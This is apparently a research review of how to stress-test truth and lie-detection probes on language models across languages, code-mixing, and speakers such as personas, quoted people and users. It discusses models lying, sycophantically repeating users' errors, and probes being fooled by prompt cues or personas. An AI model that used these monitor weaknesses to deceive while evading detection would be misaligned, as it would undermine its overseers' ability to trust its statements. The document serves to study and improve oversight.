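A tester holds out the language by training a probe on statements in one language, usually English, and scoring it on statements in another. Translating a single dataset keeps the subject and format nearly constant, so the effect of changing the language can be easier to isolate than that of most other shifts. But a fact used in training can't also appear in the test set in translation. Otherwise, a probe that had memorised "Paris is in France" could recognise "París está en Francia" without having learned anything general.

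A dataset about translation tests transfer to a new topic, not a new language. The Spanish–English set from Marks and Tegmark, for example, consists of English sentences stating what a Spanish word means.

### Three causes of a lower score

Suppose a probe scores 0.95 in English and 0.70 in a second language. The score may be lower because the model lacks the facts in that language, because it has them but encodes truth differently, or because the translation changed the items.

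**Missing knowledge.** *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 models roughly 800 questions in 13 languages, such as which country Mumbai is in. Llama-3-8B was wrong 4.6% of the time when asked in the language of the country concerned and 25.8% of the time in other languages. For Llama-3-70B, the error rates were 2.4% and 9.9%. English can also be the weaker language. Several models correctly answered that Rashed Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic but not when asked in English.

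A probe may fail in a new language because the model encodes truth differently there. Suppose English statements have activations of (2, 0) if true and (−2, 0) if false, while the same statements in another language have (0, 2) and (0, −2). A probe with w = (1, 0) separates true from false statements perfectly in English but gives every statement in the other language a score of 0. A probe with w = (0, 1) would separate the statements in that language perfectly.

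**Faulty translation.** A translation can reverse a statement's truth value, make it ambiguous or make it read oddly. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, translated TruthfulQA into Arabic and discarded 45 of its 817 questions because the translation was unclear or had lost the meaning. If a share e of the translations reverse the truth value while the label stays the same, an AUROC of A becomes

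e + (1 − 2e) × A

*MultiHaluDet* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reports problems in 4% of the machine translations checked. Even if all of these had reversed the truth value, a score of 0.95 would fall only to 0.91. Reversals alone would have to affect about 28% of the items to lower it to 0.70. Both estimates assume that the errors affect true and false items equally and are unrelated to the probe's scores.

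### Telling the causes apart

Three checks help separate the causes. The tester can ask the model whether each statement is true, train a ceiling probe in the second language, and rescore the frozen probe on items that a fluent speaker has compared with the originals. The scores below are illustrative, not measured.

| Situation | Model's own answers correct | Frozen probe | Ceiling probe | Frozen probe, verified items only |
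|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, for comparison | 93% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Missing knowledge | 62% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Different encoding | 92% | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Faulty translation | 69% | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

The frozen probe's first score is the same in all three cases. A high ceiling points to different encoding, and a recovery on verified items points to a problem with the translation. If the ceiling and the model's own answers are both poor even on verified items, the model probably doesn't know the facts in that language. Real drops often have more than one cause, so each check may explain only part of the loss.

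A software fault can make a model seem to lack knowledge. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, initially ran DeepSeek-67B with a faulty tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. The tokeniser deleted all non-Latin script, so the model received the same empty prompt for every claim in Arabic, Chinese or Russian. After they fixed it, the AUROC of the model's verdicts on Chinese claims rose from 0.501 to 0.855. A tester can catch this fault by converting every prompt to tokens and back and checking that the text is unchanged.

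### Ceiling probes in eight languages

Ahmad and colleagues tested eight models on 1,500 claims, half of them true, in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. They prompted the models in the language of each claim to answer with the single word TRUE or FALSE. The probes read the token just before the model's answer. For each language, they trained a separate probe on 750 claims and tested it on the other 750, using the same split in all eight languages. They also scored the model's own verdict by how strongly it favoured TRUE over FALSE.

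| Model | Probe, English | Probe, other languages | Verdict, English | Verdict, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.923 | 0.893 | 0.857 | 0.740 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.927 | 0.857 | 0.834 | 0.704 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.942 | 0.891 | 0.875 | 0.861 |
| Llama-70B | 0.948 | 0.935 | 0.879 | 0.865 |
| Average of all eight | 0.935 | 0.910 | 0.870 | 0.823 |

The probes' average AUROC was only about 0.025 lower outside English, while the models' verdicts fell almost twice as much. The most extreme case was Llama-3B in Arabic, where the verdict was near chance at 0.523 but a probe reached 0.871. A tester who relied only on the model's answers would have wrongly concluded that it didn't know the facts. Poor answers are therefore good evidence of missing knowledge only when the ceiling probe also does badly.

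These are all ceiling probes. Ahmad and colleagues didn't apply an English-trained probe to another language, so their scores show that truth is readable in each language, not that one frozen probe can read it in all of them. They did find evidence that languages encode it differently. Using pairs of activations for the same claim in English and another language, they fitted a shift and a rotation:

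new h = (h − μ_other) × R + μ_English

Here μ_other and μ_English are the average activations in the two languages, and R is a matrix that rotates the activations without stretching them. Applying this map at up to three layers of the model closed 75% of the gap between English and the other languages in the model's verdicts. The map is reversible and can't add information about a claim, so the gain must come from information the model already had but didn't use. Fitting R on claims paired with the wrong English claims lowered the average AUROC in the other languages from 0.820 for the unmodified models to 0.621.

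A similar correction works on probes that predict whether a question lies within a model's knowledge. In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025), a linear map between two languages' activations made transferred probes almost as accurate as probes trained in the test language. After this mapping, probes trained on Khmer did better on other languages than on Khmer itself, so the probes can't be the only reason for their low Khmer scores. Such a map is a good way to check whether the model encodes the two languages differently, but the tester should report the frozen probe's score without it, because fitting the map requires text in the test language.

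The claims in *Fair Fact-Checking* cover a narrow range of topics, and almost three quarters of them concern twin cities, shared borders or official languages. The researchers also used existing translations without reviewing them, and some of the Polish sentences are ungrammatical because the templates don't change noun endings.

They looked at translation quality in a second dataset, using only facts that Qwen3-8B got right in English. Its accuracy in other languages was 94.7% when the question templates came from Google's translation system and 72.5% when they came from mBART-50 or M2M100. The second group had only 59 claims, and the groups may differ in other ways. Still, a gap that large is a good reason to check translations before attributing poor results to a probe.

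### English and Arabic in six models

*CrossHallu* tests transfer between languages directly, but its detector, a small neural network trained to recognise wrong answers, is more elaborate than a truth probe. Alansari and colleagues had six models answer the 772 remaining TruthfulQA questions in English and in Arabic. GPT-4o labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference answer, and agreed with a bilingual annotator on 91.1% of 180 checked items. The table gives the detector's average AUROC over six training runs.

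| Model | English to English | Arabic to Arabic | English to Arabic | Arabic to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

The second column is the ceiling for English-to-Arabic transfer, and the first is the ceiling for the reverse. Alansari and colleagues write that changing the language lowered performance in every model, but for Phi-4-mini the English-trained detector did as well on Arabic as the Arabic-trained one. For SILMA-9B, a model optimised for Arabic, the detector worked within each language but did worse than chance when transferred in either direction. For Aya-23-8B, most of the loss was in one direction. A tester therefore can't assume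 that a result from one model, or from one direction of transfer, applies to another.

The test sets had 193 answers per language, so differences of a few hundredths may be noise, but the gap between SILMA-9B and Phi-4-mini is much too large to be noise. SILMA's failure seems to come from the change of language, because a detector trained on a separate set of Arabic questions scored 0.74 on the Arabic TruthfulQA answers, compared with 0.43 for the English-trained one.

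These results may not carry over to ordinary truth probes, because the detector doesn't take the activation vectors as input. Its inputs include how much the activations change from one selected layer to the next, similar measures for the model's attention, and statistics about the probabilities of the generated tokens. In SILMA-9B, a detector using only the layer-change features had an English-to-Arabic AUROC of 0.32, while one using only attention and token probabilities reached 0.75. Some signals of error therefore transferred, but the relationship between the layer-change features and error reversed. A linear probe on the activations could behave like either detector or like neither.

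The normalisation also makes the transfer test easier than real use. For transfer between languages, Alansari and colleagues rescaled each feature to follow a standard bell curve, separately for the training and test data. If a feature is lower for every Arabic answer than for any English one, this step removes the difference. A frozen probe checking its first Arabic message would have no set of Arabic answers to rescale against. The step uses the distribution of the whole test set, though not its labels. Like subtracting an average score, it also assumes that wrong answers are about equally common in both languages.

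To predict performance in use, a tester should fix the normalisation on the training data, or on a separate sample of unlabelled text in the new language if such a sample will be available in use. A probe's best threshold can also differ between languages, so the tester should report each language's errors at the threshold actually used.

### Hindi mixed with English

Many people mix languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-mixing. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, tested linear probes on Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. To make the test items, Singh took 2,242 Hindi questions with their passages and replaced some of the content words with English ones from a dictionary, aiming for 40%. Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B then answered the questions, and the probes read either the last token of the prompt or the last token of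 the answer.

| Probe's training language | AUROC on Hinglish | Average difference from a probe trained on Hinglish |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.876 to 0.939 | −0.03 |
| Hindi | 0.939 to 0.991 | +0.01 |

Singh concludes that the signal survives code-mixing well. The scores are high for all three models, but there are several reasons to be cautious.

Singh trained the Hindi probes on all the Hindi data, and the Hinglish questions are edited copies of the Hindi ones, so the Hinglish test repeats training passages and questions with some words changed. This overlap could explain part of the Hindi probes' advantage over the English probes, which Singh attributes to shared grammar and script.

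The labels are a second problem. An answer counted as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer based on the passage, so the probes predict agreement with that reference rather than truth. By this measure, Mistral-7B correctly answered 17 of the 2,242 Hindi questions and fewer than 1% of the Hinglish ones. Its AUROC of 0.991 therefore depends on about 20 correct answers, and moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the score by about 0.05. Some answers marked wrong may also have been correct but in the wrong language, since an English answer shares no words with a Hindi reference. A probe could then score well by detecting the language of the answer.

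The English-trained probes also did better on Hinglish than on English for every model and token position. For example, the Llama-3.1-8B probe at the end of the answer scored 0.81 in English and 0.92 in Hinglish. This is probably because the wrong answers in the Hinglish set are easier to spot than those in the English set, not because mixing languages makes truth easier to detect.

A stronger test would use messages written by people, with human labels and similar numbers of correct and incorrect answers. People who write Hinglish vary their spelling and often write Hindi words in Latin script, which dictionary substitution doesn't reproduce.

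### A perfect score in five languages

The highest cross-language scores come from Nyoma, who trained a probe on lies and honest answers in English and tested it in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The AUROC was 1.000 in all four. The model was again the very small Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the facts were all about capital cities. Nyoma doesn't state the number of facts, but the other probe experiments in *Rift* use a few dozen at most.

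As in Nyoma's subject tests, only the lies followed an invitation to play a fiction game. Translating the invitation, for example into Russian, preserves its meaning, so a probe that detects the invitation would score 1.000 in every language.

Nyoma ruled out prompt length as the explanation. Adding filler to the honest prompts raised their average length from 42.8 to 72.9 tokens, the same as the lie prompts, and the AUROC was still 1.000. But the filler contains no invitation to play a game, so this control can't rule out the game cue.

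Probes did clearly worse when the prompt asked for a lie in a different way. Nyoma wrote a second kind of prompt, a bluffing game in which the model tries to make the user believe something false. When probes trained on one kind of prompt were tested on the other, the average AUROC was 0.873 within the same model family and 0.821 across families. These tests were in English, and the perfect scores in other languages did not predict the drop. The bluffing prompt still tells the model to deceive, so it doesn't separate lying from being told to lie.

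A wording-only classifier like the one Garg used needs adapting to catch this kind of cue. Across languages it would usually score near chance because the languages share few words, and a tester might conclude that no cue had survived translation. Translating the test prompts back into English first would be better. On Nyoma's data, the classifier would then probably recognise the game prompt and score close to 1, showing that the cue had survived.

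The cue can also be in the answers. For one dataset, Alvi and colleagues paired correct reference answers with wrong answers written by a small language model, then translated both. If the wrong answers tend to be longer or more detailed, they will probably stay that way in French or Bangla.

### When to hold out the language

A language test is worth running if the probe will monitor users who write in several languages or mix them. The test should cover the languages and scripts those users write in, including sentences that mix languages. English results are a poor substitute, but many probe studies report only those. The experiments in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, for example, were entirely in English.

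Holding out the language matters most for languages that the model supports weakly. Alvi and colleagues' detector, which uses statistics from many layers of Mistral-7B, had an AUROC of 0.984 on English question answering, 0.962 on French, 0.891 on Bangla and 0.785 on Amharic. They don't make clear whether they trained it only on English, so the decline can't be attributed to transfer alone. Either way, someone who tested only French would have badly overestimated how well the detector works in Amharic.

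Ceiling probes are especially important when holding out a language. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained probes to detect grammatical errors in 17 languages and found that they transferred less well between more distant languages (r = −0.66). But in Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, the probes were at or below chance even in their own language, and three of those four were among the four most distant languages. Excluding all four halved the share of variance that distance explained. Poor transfer to a distant language may therefore mean only that this kind of probe doesn't work in that language, even when trained on it.

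Rahbar also shows why a study of many languages should use languages, not pairs of languages, as its units of analysis. The 17 languages give 272 ordered pairs, but each language appears in 32 of them, so the pairs aren't independent. One apparent effect of distance had a p-value of 0.0006 when Rahbar used pairs as the units and 0.155 when Rahbar used languages.

For two languages that the model handles well, such as English and Spanish, a high score mainly shows that the probe doesn't depend on English words, because most rival labels stay the same in translation. The early-layer probes that inverted on negated sentences in Poulis and colleagues' experiments could still pass a Spanish test with only affirmative sentences. Developers whose users write only in English should therefore test polarity, format and speaker first.

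When a language test is needed, it is more informative if combined with one of those changes. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) has a multilingual set of short, matched true and false statements that can serve as a starting point. The tester can add negated versions in each language, then place some of the claims in conversations where the user wants a false answer. Scoring each combination separately shows whether a failure comes from the language, from the other change, or only from the two combined.

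## Hold out the speaker

When an honest assistant states facts, it believes every true claim it makes, so a probe trained on such text could track either truth or the speaker's belief. Holding out the speaker means testing the probe on text where the two differ, such as the replies of a model playing a flat-earther.

"Speaker" can mean a person quoted in the text, a character in the context, a persona the model plays, or a user whose view the model may repeat. The table shows how two ideal probes, one that tracks truth and one that tracks what the speaker believes, would score the claim in italics.

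| Role | Example | Truth-tracking probe | Speaker-tracking probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted person | Maria, who is bad at geography, insists that *Paris is in Belgium* | Low | High |
| Character in the context | Maxi leaves chocolate in the blue cupboard, and someone moves it while Maxi is away. *The chocolate is in the green cupboard* | High | Low |
| Persona | The system prompt tells the model to be a flat-earther, and it replies that *the Earth is a globe* | High | Low |
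| User | The user thinks that 7 × 6 is 48, and the model replies that *7 × 6 is 48* | Low | High |

With quotations, a probe could also be tracking whether the speaker is quoted accurately. The sentence about Maria is true if she does insist on the claim, even though the claim is false. The sentence and the claim end at the same full stop, so a probe reading that token could be scoring either one. To separate them, the tester can first state what Maria said, then vary the accuracy of the quotation and the truth of the claim independently.

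A model can represent both what a character believes and what is true in the story. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which linear probes on two 7-billion-parameter models could read the two separately for a story's protagonist. Later work found that the models' representations of the true state were fairly stable, while their representations of characters' beliefs shifted with irrelevant changes to the prompt. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) has a template that would suit a probe test. It gives an object's real colour and the colour someone believes it to be in random order, so a colour's position doesn't reveal which it is.

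### Alice, Bob and the middle layers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, designed the experiment that most later speaker tests resemble. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". For example, Bob accepts a sum only if the first digit of the answer is one too high, as in 34 + 25 = 69.

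The researchers trained probes only on Alice prompts, where the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give. As in Jayabahu's ally and rival game, the training data can't show whether a probe has learned to detect the correct answer or the model's upcoming answer. The researchers then applied the frozen probes to Bob prompts.

Scoring the probes on all of Bob's questions could hide whether they track the truth or Bob's answers. In the dataset about regional capitals, Bob says yes if a city is the largest in its region, so he is often right. On the harder questions, a probe trained on Bob's answers predicted the truth with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained on correct answers. Mallen and colleagues therefore also scored the probes on just the questions where Alice and Bob disagree. On those questions, an AUROC of 1 means the probe ranks answers as Alice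 would, and 0 means it ranks them as Bob would.

Early layers gave little signal. In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice prompts usually continued to track the truth in Bob prompts, but in later layers some tracked Bob's answers instead. The truth was still readable at the final layer, where a ceiling probe trained on correct labels in Bob prompts reached 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice prompts.

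To choose a layer without using Bob's data, the researchers took the earliest one that satisfied

AUROC − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC at any layer − 0.5)

on new Alice examples. If the best layer scores 0.90, for instance, the rule picks the first layer that reaches 0.88. The table shows how well the probes did on Bob prompts at the chosen layer. It uses the same formula as Garg's share of the available range. The floor is a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling is a probe trained on correct answers in Alice prompts.

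| Probe trained on Alice prompts | Range recovered, all questions | Range recovered, easy training questions and hard test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, end of prompt | 81% | 68% |
| Difference of means, end of prompt | 76% | 69% |
| Logistic regression, both possible answers | 89% | 75% |
| Burns and colleagues' unsupervised method | 66% | 54% |

The probe in the third row reads the activations for the prompt followed by each possible answer. Its 75% corresponds to an AUROC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

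These results are encouraging, but the models were small and each learned only one kind of mistake. The prompts also mix two of the speaker roles. In the arithmetic datasets, Bob gives the answer. In four other datasets, the prompt asks whether Bob *thinks* something, so a model that reports Bob's mistaken view has answered correctly.

The layer rule can also conflict with the polarity test, because it favours early layers, where negation can invert a probe's scores. A tester should check both speaker and polarity before choosing a layer.

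### Unsupervised probes and a character's opinion

Burns and colleagues' unsupervised method searches for a model's knowledge by requiring consistent answers, but a character's opinions can be consistent too. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the method's training objective can't tell the two apart. For each question, the loss is

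[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probe's outputs for the two answers. Let a equal 1 if a character named Alice would say yes and 0 if she would say no. A probe that outputs p(yes) = a and p(no) = 1 − a has a loss of

[a − a]² + min{a, 1 − a}² = 0

which is the lowest possible. The same holds for any yes-or-no property of the question, so the loss gives no reason to prefer truth.

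In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They added a sentence giving the opinion of someone named Alice, chosen at random. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to classify the reviews. Logistic regression trained on correct labels still worked well, as expected, because a random opinion matches the correct label only half the time.

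The probes may not have represented Alice's opinion as an opinion. The researchers point out that the prompt states her view and then ends with "positive" or "negative", so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the two words match.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. In it, Alice classifies short texts by topic and always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but she hasn't yet given an answer for the text being tested. Almost half of the probes trained with Burns and colleagues' method predicted her wrong answers about companies. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights. Two other unsupervised methods remained accurate, so fewer methods fail when the opinion is only implied.

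In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea with maths problems and Llama-3.1-8B. Each problem had a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, whereas extra punctuation usually changed it by less than 5 and a different verb tense by less than 2. The methods included prompting and a probe trained on labelled "larger than" statements, so labels from an easier task are not a reliable safeguard.

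### What an earlier statement does to the next one

What a speaker said earlier can also affect a probe. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten and colleagues placed related premises before the claim being probed. For instance, the prompt might say that New York is in the northern hemisphere before giving an answer about its shortest day. They trained probes on claims without premises, then tested them with premises added.

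In Llama-2-7B, a logistic-regression probe gave the claims an average probability of 0.50 when they stood alone. The average rose to 0.78 after premises that supported the claim and fell to 0.24 after premises that contradicted it. These shifts are reasonable for a probe that takes context into account, but unrelated premises moved the probability about 90% as far as relevant ones. Training on claims with premises lowered that figure to 58%.

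The prompt sometimes called a premise incorrect, so the researchers could test whether a model accepts what the prompt asserts or relies on its own judgement of the premise. In later layers, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B responded more to what the prompt asserted than the base version did. A speaker's early falsehood might therefore change a probe's scores for later claims, especially in a chat model. The prompts didn't name any speakers, so the experiment didn't test whether it matters who makes the assertion. A test that adds a speaker's earlier statements should include unrelated statements as a control.

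### A user who suggests an answer

Test prompts that state a plain opinion may be enough to make a model repeat a user's mistake, without the expert biographies that Ying and colleagues used for sycophantic lies. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's incorrect opinion 63.7% of the time on average, and changing the user's stated expertise shifted the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points for any model.

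However, models might follow any answer that appears in the prompt, not just the user's. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) has a good design for separating these explanations. It attributes the same wrong claim to either the user or another source, and also tests prompts in which the two give different wrong answers. Running a probe on the same claim under each attribution would show whether the probe's score depends on the user's view in particular.

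There is some evidence that a model's deference to users is partly separate from its factual accuracy. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), shifting Gemma-3's activations along a truth direction made its answers more accurate but did little to stop the model from changing them under user pressure. Shifting the activations along a separate sycophancy direction greatly reduced those changes.

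Even a user who offers no opinion can affect a probe's score. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answers were correct, then applied it unchanged to the answers the model gave after a follow-up message. When the user simply asked again and the model repeated a wrong answer, the probe's score rose on 79 of 80 questions. Tran concludes that the probe tracks whether the model sticks to an answer. However, the score also rose when a wrong answer became correct and fell when a correct one became wrong, as a truth probe's should. The evidence that the probe does not track truth therefore comes from the repeated errors, and that pattern did not hold on new questions for four of the other models. Testers should still include repeated wrong answers, because a test with only changed answers would miss this problem.

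### Fifteen personas that contradict the facts

The most thorough persona test is in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, by von Klinski and colleagues. They wrote system prompts for 15 personas, five from the real world (such as a conspiracy theorist), five fictional (such as a wizard from Harry Potter) and five historical (such as a medieval physician). The prompts describe the persona but don't say how to answer. For each of 1,486 yes-or-no questions, three models each wrote one reply as a helpful assistant and one in character, for a total of 8,916 replies. The researchers kept only questions that all three models answered correctly as an assistant and incorrectly as the persona.

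They first scored each reply under the prompt that had produced it. Every true reply then followed the assistant prompt and every false one followed a persona prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score by recognising the prompt. They therefore also scored both replies under the same persona prompt. This removed the prompt cue and reversed two other cues, because the true reply was out of character and usually less probable as text.

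Three further tests set truth against a single rival label at a time.

| Rival label | Situation | True reply | False reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | A game rewards wrong answers, and the model has been giving them. It now has to say whether 11 is prime | Yes | No |
| Persona's belief | The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 but doesn't have to say so | 42 | 13 |
| Compliance | The model must give 7 + 6 in square brackets | (13) | [11] |

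The next table gives the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The first two columns of scores are averages over the 15 personas. The earlier probes are named after researchers who developed them, and two versions use the Marks and Bürger data.

| Probe | What it learned to distinguish | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe | True and false statements, including some after an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
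| Marks/Bürger Truth | True and false bare statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | Honest and deceptive characters | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Zou RepE | Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
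| Cooney | Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Cundy | True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| MacDiarmid | "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Self-Description | "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

When the two replies follow different prompts, the Cooney and Cundy probes look equally good. When both replies follow the persona prompt, the Cundy probe's score barely changes, but the Cooney probe's score falls from 0.901 to 0.328. Moving a reply to a prompt that didn't produce it can't explain the fall, because the Cooney probe scored 0.991 when both replies followed the assistant prompt.

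Training data probably explains part of the difference. The four probes that changed least were all trained on true and false text in the same context. The Cooney probe was trained on conversations whose system prompt told the model to be honest or deceptive. Matching the context isn't always enough, however. On Gemma 4 31B, the Marks/Bürger Lie probe fell from 0.672 to 0.215.

The earlier probes did worst on the compliance test. All but one ranked wrong answers in the requested format above correct answers in the wrong format, and the exception ranked false above true on other tests.

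### Separating truth from compliance in training

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. A third of the data are affirmative statements and a third are negated ones. In both, the user asks for a fact, so the true statement is also the one that follows the instruction. In the remaining third, the system prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer. For example, the model is told to answer "No" to everything, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training label still marks "Yes" as true, although "No" follows the instruction and receives more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability.

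A probe that tracked compliance would therefore be wrong on about a third of the training data. Training can reduce those errors only by finding a direction that ranks the true answer higher in both situations.

This also partly explains the perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests. The tests use new questions, but they set truth against the same two alternatives as the training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* acknowledges that success on these tests is unsurprising. The training data didn't include personas with false beliefs, but three earlier probes also scored 1.000 on the test that uses them.

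The persona results are better evidence, although the shared prompt reverses likelihood and compliance too. Under the shared persona prompt, changing only the token it read, from the statement's last token to the marker at the end of the text, raised the Marks/Bürger Truth probe's score from 0.607 to 0.898. Adding the chat format gave 0.885, and then adding the questions with forced wrong answers gave 0.976. Token position therefore mattered more than the new training data for personas, but the training data mattered more for compliance, where the score stayed below 0.17 until the researchers added the forced wrong answers.

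A probe can pass all three tests and still fail with personas. On Gemma 4, the Cooney probe scored at least 0.990 on all three but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt, so some other rival label must be involved. The new probe did worst on fictional characters, scoring 0.892 for the wizard on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3 27B.

### Whether role-playing changes what a model represents as true

Sturgeon and colleagues asked whether a model that plays Darwin comes to represent Darwin's mistakes as true. For each of ten historical figures and five typical characters from past eras, they compared false claims the person would have accepted, such as the existence of a light-carrying aether, with false claims on similar topics the person would have rejected. Both kinds of claim are false today, so present-day truth can't explain a difference between their scores.

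The models were Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B. The researchers placed each claim in the user's turn, so the scores are for text the model read while in character. They rescaled the scores so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and ordinary true ones averaged 1.

Prompting the model to play a character, or training it on 300 answers in character, changed what it said much more than how it represented the claims. In the 70B model, this training raised the scores of the claims the character would have accepted only from about 0.38 to 0.43. Their scores before training were probably due to the claims sounding plausible. When challenged, the trained model defended these claims only 14% of the time.

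A more intensive method, Open Character Training, raised the scores by about 0.12, and the model defended the claims 62% of the time. The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly more generally. This raised scores for false claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28. A persona created by a prompt is therefore a poor substitute for one created by extensive training.

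The plain-text probe fell to chance in some layers once the statements were in a chat template, so Sturgeon and colleagues could not have attributed low scores in those layers to the persona. They relied mainly on layer 56 of the 70B model, where the probe's AUROC was close to the 0.98 or so reached by a probe trained in the chat format. This check supports their choice of layer, but it doesn't rule out that a persona prompt makes the probe track something else, such as plausibility.

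### Whose belief counts

Before using any of these scores to judge a lie detector, the tester has to decide whether a flat-earther who says that the Earth is flat is lying. Von Klinski and colleagues say yes, because they define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no reason to lie. They defend this definition on practical grounds, because the user receives the same false information whatever is happening inside the model.

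The opposing view is that a lie contradicts what its speaker believes, and that the speaker here is the persona. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a model probably does represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because this would help it predict the text they write. But this doesn't show that the persona's belief replaces the assistant's. Mallen and colleagues considered a "chameleon" hypothesis, in which a model keeps one central representation of truth and adjusts only its output to suit the context. The small effects of prompting in Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments fit this hypothesis better than the effects of emergent misalignment do.

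The labels depend on whose belief counts. If the persona's belief counts, every reply in von Klinski and colleagues' original set is honest, because the assistant and the persona each say what they believe. With no lies in the data, AUROC is undefined. When both replies follow the persona prompt, counting the persona's belief reverses every label, so each AUROC becomes 1 minus its original value.

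| Probe and model, same persona prompt | Assistant's belief counts | Persona's belief counts |
|---|---|---|
| New probe, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.976 | 0.024 |
| Cundy, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.901 | 0.099 |
| Cooney, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.328 | 0.672 |
| Cooney, Gemma 4 31B | 0.171 | 0.829 |

The probe that had scored best now scores worst, and the Cooney probe on Gemma 4 is now fairly good at detecting statements that the persona would reject. It may be tracking the persona's beliefs, since a flat-earther who has just called the Earth a globe could sincerely answer "yes" when asked whether they were lying. But its near-perfect score on the Nora test counts against this explanation, because a probe that tracked Nora's private belief would have failed that test.

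The assistant's belief is the better standard for catching false information. It is less suitable for detecting deceit, because a user who asks the assistant to play a flat-earther isn't deceived when it says the earth is flat. The user's expectations can also matter, as in Ying and colleagues' expectation-inverted lies.

Training can also change what the assistant believes. If a fine-tuned model sincerely repeats a falsehood even as a helpful assistant, the falsehood counts as honest under labels based on the model's current answers, but as a lie under labels based on the original model's answers. A tester of such a model should collect both sets of answers before training the probe and separately score the cases where they differ.

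## Check which test results predict failures in realistic use

A shift test helps a developer only if probes that do badly on it also tend to do badly in real use. To check this, researchers would need to train many probes on the same model, freeze each probe's weights and cut-off, and score it on held-out topics, formats, polarities, languages and speakers. They would then run the probes on live conversations and see which test scores predicted the probes' errors there.

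Such a study would need many replies and many probes. To find the lies a probe missed, the researchers would have to check a random sample of replies, not just the flagged ones. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten lies. Suppose one test's scores have a rank correlation of 0.65 with live performance and another's have 0.30, where 1 means the two rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated. If the two correlations are treated as independent, the researchers would need around 75 probes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

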